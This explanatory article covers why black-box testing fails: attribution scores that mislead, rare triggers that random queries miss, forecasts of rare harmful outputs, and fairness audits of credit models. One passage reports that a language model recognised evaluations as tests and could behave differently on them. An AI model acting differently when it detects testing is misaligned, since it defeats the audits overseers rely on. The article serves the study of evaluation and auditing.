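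The proof uses the same trick in general:

1. Pick any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling.
2. Build a model for each behaviour, leaving the outputs further away undecided.
3. Adjust those distant outputs until the feature's score reaches a chosen number. This is possible because the score subtracts an average that includes distant cases.
4. The two models now have the same score, so a rule that uses only the score must treat them alike.

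If the rule outputs "rising" with probability $h$, it is right with probability $h$ for the first model and $1-h$ for the second, so it does no better than a biased coin.

The same method can give a score of zero to a feature that matters. If the lender's formula applied only up to an income of 5,000, and the estimate rose by 0.03 for every thousand above that, the average would be 0.30 and income would score 0. Yet a small change in the applicant's income would have the same effect as before.

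This problem affects a single fixed model, unlike the instability that comes from retraining. The theorem applies only if some of the reference group lies outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns and the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend there, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply if the tester knows that the model is linear. In that case, dividing income's score of 0.10 by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, −2 thousand, gives the correct slope of −0.05. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but did not prove one.

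The theorem describes the worst case, which might not occur in trained models. To check, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved features by up to 10% of their range to see how each network behaved, then tested whether the attributions could predict that behavior. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

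One of the two tasks was unfair to SHAP because it relied on a high score being a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Under the lender's formula, income scores 0.10 for somebody who earns 4,000 and −0.10 for somebody who earns 8,000, but a rise in income lowers both estimates. The test's rule would fail even on a linear model. This objection doesn't apply to the other task, which used only the size of the score to judge whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all.

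### Asking the model directly

Testers can often avoid the problem by querying the model about the change that interests them. Two queries, at 4,000 and 5,000, show whether another 1,000 a month would help this applicant. They also distinguish the two models in the table, which no computation on the attribution could do.

Direct queries can establish that a feature has almost no effect if the tester knows how fast the model's estimate can change with that feature. Suppose the estimate can change by at most 0.20 per 1,000 of income. The tester queries the model at every 100 from 3,000 to 5,000, which takes 21 queries, and gets the same estimate each time. Every income in that range is within 50 of a tested value, so the estimate stays within 0.01 of that result throughout the range.

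The number of queries needed to detect a shift in the output grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels may contain a watermark, and about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This estimate assumes that the output can't change faster than the pixels do. A black-box tester rarely knows such a limit, and a model made of decision trees has none, because its output jumps at every split.

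### One input in a million

Random queries are unlikely to reveal behaviour that needs a rare trigger. If one input in a million sets it off, the chance that 10,000 random queries include at least one such input is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

| Random queries | Chance of at least one trigger |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

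Averaging over the test cases does not help detect a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one in a million queries, it adds only a millionth to the average shift, even if it moves the output from 0 to 1. Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would receive about 1,000 containing the trigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions daily.

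A trigger may also be rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter. Suppose one test drive in 1,000 is snowy. If the tester makes 100 drives, there is a 90% chance that none is snowy. In that case, the tester can't distinguish a car that never fails from one that fails on every snowy trip. If half the owner's trips are in snow, the true failure rate is either 0% or 50%, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of the two cars.

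Srivastava also proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. If the triggers are scattered at random, every answer before the first hit is the same as a safe model's, so it gives no clue about where to look next. Real triggers are often easier to guess. A tester who thinks of snow can drive the car in it, and one such drive may be more useful than thousands of random ones.

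### Estimating what the test didn't show

Some methods estimate rare behaviour from a small test. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears during the test. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. For example, the worst of 10 queries might produce a harmful answer with probability $10^{-8}$, the worst of 100 with probability $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-2}$. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of $10^{-1}$, and the worst of 100,000 about one in three.

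The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. It used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest of up to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in use. It fails when only a specific trigger causes the behavior, because every ordinary query then has a probability of zero and there is no trend to extend.

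In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. To study excessively long answers, they generate random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, and search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as long. They repeat this until the answers reach the length of interest. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, six rounds reach answers so long that only one random prompt in a million would produce them. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, but it works only for behaviour that varies by degree, as length does. The probabilities also apply only to prompts from the paper's random generator, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

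A developer with records of real use can replay them to test a new model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. Across 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, the typical estimated rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it can't measure the effect of a one-in-a-million trigger.

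A model can also behave differently on inputs that look like tests, and artificial inputs are often easy to recognise. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified conventional evaluations as tests almost every time, but real conversations only 5.4% of the time. An audit that relies on artificial inputs is therefore good evidence about those inputs but weaker evidence about ordinary use. Auditors should start from real records where they can, make small and plausible edits, and check that the unedited records give the same outputs the service originally gave. This check also helps guard against an auditor being shown the wrong model. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) warn that a dishonest lender could present a different model with similar accuracy but explanations that hide the original's bias.

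### When gender scores zero

Lenders usually leave gender out of their models to comply with the law. Changing an applicant's gender then can't change the estimate, so a removal test gives gender a score of zero. The lender may still treat women worse. For example, a model that declines all applicants who have taken a recent career break, and only those applicants, will decline women more often if they are more likely to have taken one.

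| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have taken a career break | 40% | 10% |
| Declined | 40% | 10% |
| Approved | 60% | 90% |

Women's approval rate is two thirds of men's. US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. In lending, too, US law distinguishes disparate treatment (using a protected trait or a stand-in for it) from disparate impact (a neutral rule with unequal results). The gap alone doesn't show whether the lender has broken the law. The score for gender is zero whether or not career breaks predict default. If they do, the lender may be able to defend the rule as a business necessity, but if they don't, women lose loans for no good reason.

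Leaving gender out of the data can even make a model unfair. In an example from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, women with three years of work experience are creditworthy, but most past borrowers were men. A model without gender data applies the pattern for men to everyone, approving applicants with five years' experience and declining those with three. It turns away creditworthy women, and the lender loses their business.

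Testers can find such effects with the same queries if they measure how the gap between groups changes. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) remove a feature by giving every applicant the same baseline value, without retraining the model, and check whether it then treats men and women alike. In the example, recording "no career break" for everyone closes the gap of 30 percentage points, which identifies career breaks as the feature responsible. The tester needs to know or estimate the applicants' gender, even though the model doesn't use it.

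Hurlin and colleagues found that, on one set of loan records, most models that did not use gender passed their fairness tests, but some highly non-linear ones failed. Holding a single feature constant could make a model pass while keeping its overall accuracy. Some of the features responsible were only weakly correlated with gender, so a lender looking only for strong correlations would have missed them.

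A feature that correlates only weakly with a trait such as gender can still reveal that trait exactly for some people. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 2% of women and no men have a record of maternity pay. The correlation between the record and gender is only 0.10, yet everyone with the record is a woman. Sharma (2026), a researcher at the lending company Upstart, therefore looks for the single most revealing value or range of each feature in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

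Sharma also adjusts the threshold for the size of the group. Suppose a lender flags a postcode only if 95% of its applicants belong to the group. If the group makes up half of all applicants, its members must be 19 times as likely as other applicants to live there. If it makes up 3%, they must be 614 times as likely. Requiring a ratio of 19 for both groups lowers the smaller group's threshold to 37%. A flag still doesn't prove wrongdoing. For example, credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, but lenders generally accept their use.

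### Testing features together

Some features also reveal gender only in combination. Suppose a bank offers two types of account and two card designs, each equally popular with men and women. All the women choose account 1 with design 1 or account 2 with design 2, and all the men choose the other pairings. Neither choice alone predicts gender, but the two together identify it exactly, so a model that declines the women's pairings declines every woman and no man. Checking each feature's correlation with gender would miss this, and so would Sharma's test, which examines one feature at a time.

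Fixing a feature works better here. If the tester enters account 1 for everybody, the model declines half of the women and half of the men, and the gap disappears. But fixing one feature fails if another can replace it, as with the missed payment and the court judgment, so the tester then has to fix both together.

Another way to test a whole group is to train a second model to predict gender from it. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, did this with 30,000 credit card records from Taiwan. Given one random woman and one random man, their best model could tell which was which 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the credit models contain hidden discrimination that standard fairness checks miss, but this evidence doesn't establish that. It shows that the records contain some information about gender, which a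 credit model may make little use of. Their credit model passed all three fairness checks, with nearly equal outcomes for men and women.

Other tests of discrimination need information that prediction shifts don't contain. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) propose using the lender's profits to measure discrimination in loan pricing. They apply this measure to about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform.

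### Relying on a feature doesn't make it a cause

A model can rely heavily on a feature that has no effect on the outcome in the world. Suppose illness leads people both to take career breaks and to default, and career breaks themselves do no harm. Among 1,000 borrowers, the records might be:

| | Career break | No career break |
|---|---|---|
| Recently ill | 48 of 160 default (30%) | 12 of 40 default (30%) |
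| Not recently ill | 4 of 80 default (5%) | 36 of 720 default (5%) |
| All borrowers | 52 of 240 default (22%) | 48 of 760 default (6%) |

A model whose only input is career breaks will estimate a risk of 0.22 for people who have taken one and 0.06 for everybody else. A tester who edits that field will correctly measure a shift of about 0.15, but persuading borrowers not to take breaks would not prevent any defaults. Conversely, losing a job may cause default, but if a model already uses missed payments, its prediction may hardly change with job loss.

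To estimate effects in the world, researchers need a causal model, a description of what influences what. If illness is the only common cause of career breaks and default, comparing people with the same health gives the right answer. In each health row, the default rate is the same with and without a break, so the effect is zero. If the records omit a second common cause, such as caring for a sick relative, the same comparison can give the wrong answer. Querying the lender's model can't reveal the omission, because it provides information only about the model.

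Causal models can also help with the question about gender. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant been of the other gender, with everything that depends on gender changed as well. Suppose women take more career breaks because they do more of the caring at home. Changing an applicant from a man to a woman then raises the chance of a break from 10% to 40%, which also raises the chance of a refusal. But suppose the gap exists only because the lender advertised to mothers returning to work, so women with career breaks were more likely to apply. Changing an applicant's gender would then leave the career record unchanged and have no effect on the decision. The lender's model and data could be identical in both cases.

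Sonna and Grastien (2025) also rely on outside knowledge in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They match people from different groups who are equally suited to a loan, then look for features that act as unjustified stand-ins for a protected trait. In the work experience example, they would match a woman with three years to a man with five. The comparison is fair only if the two are equally suited to the loan, and establishing that requires evidence about borrowers.
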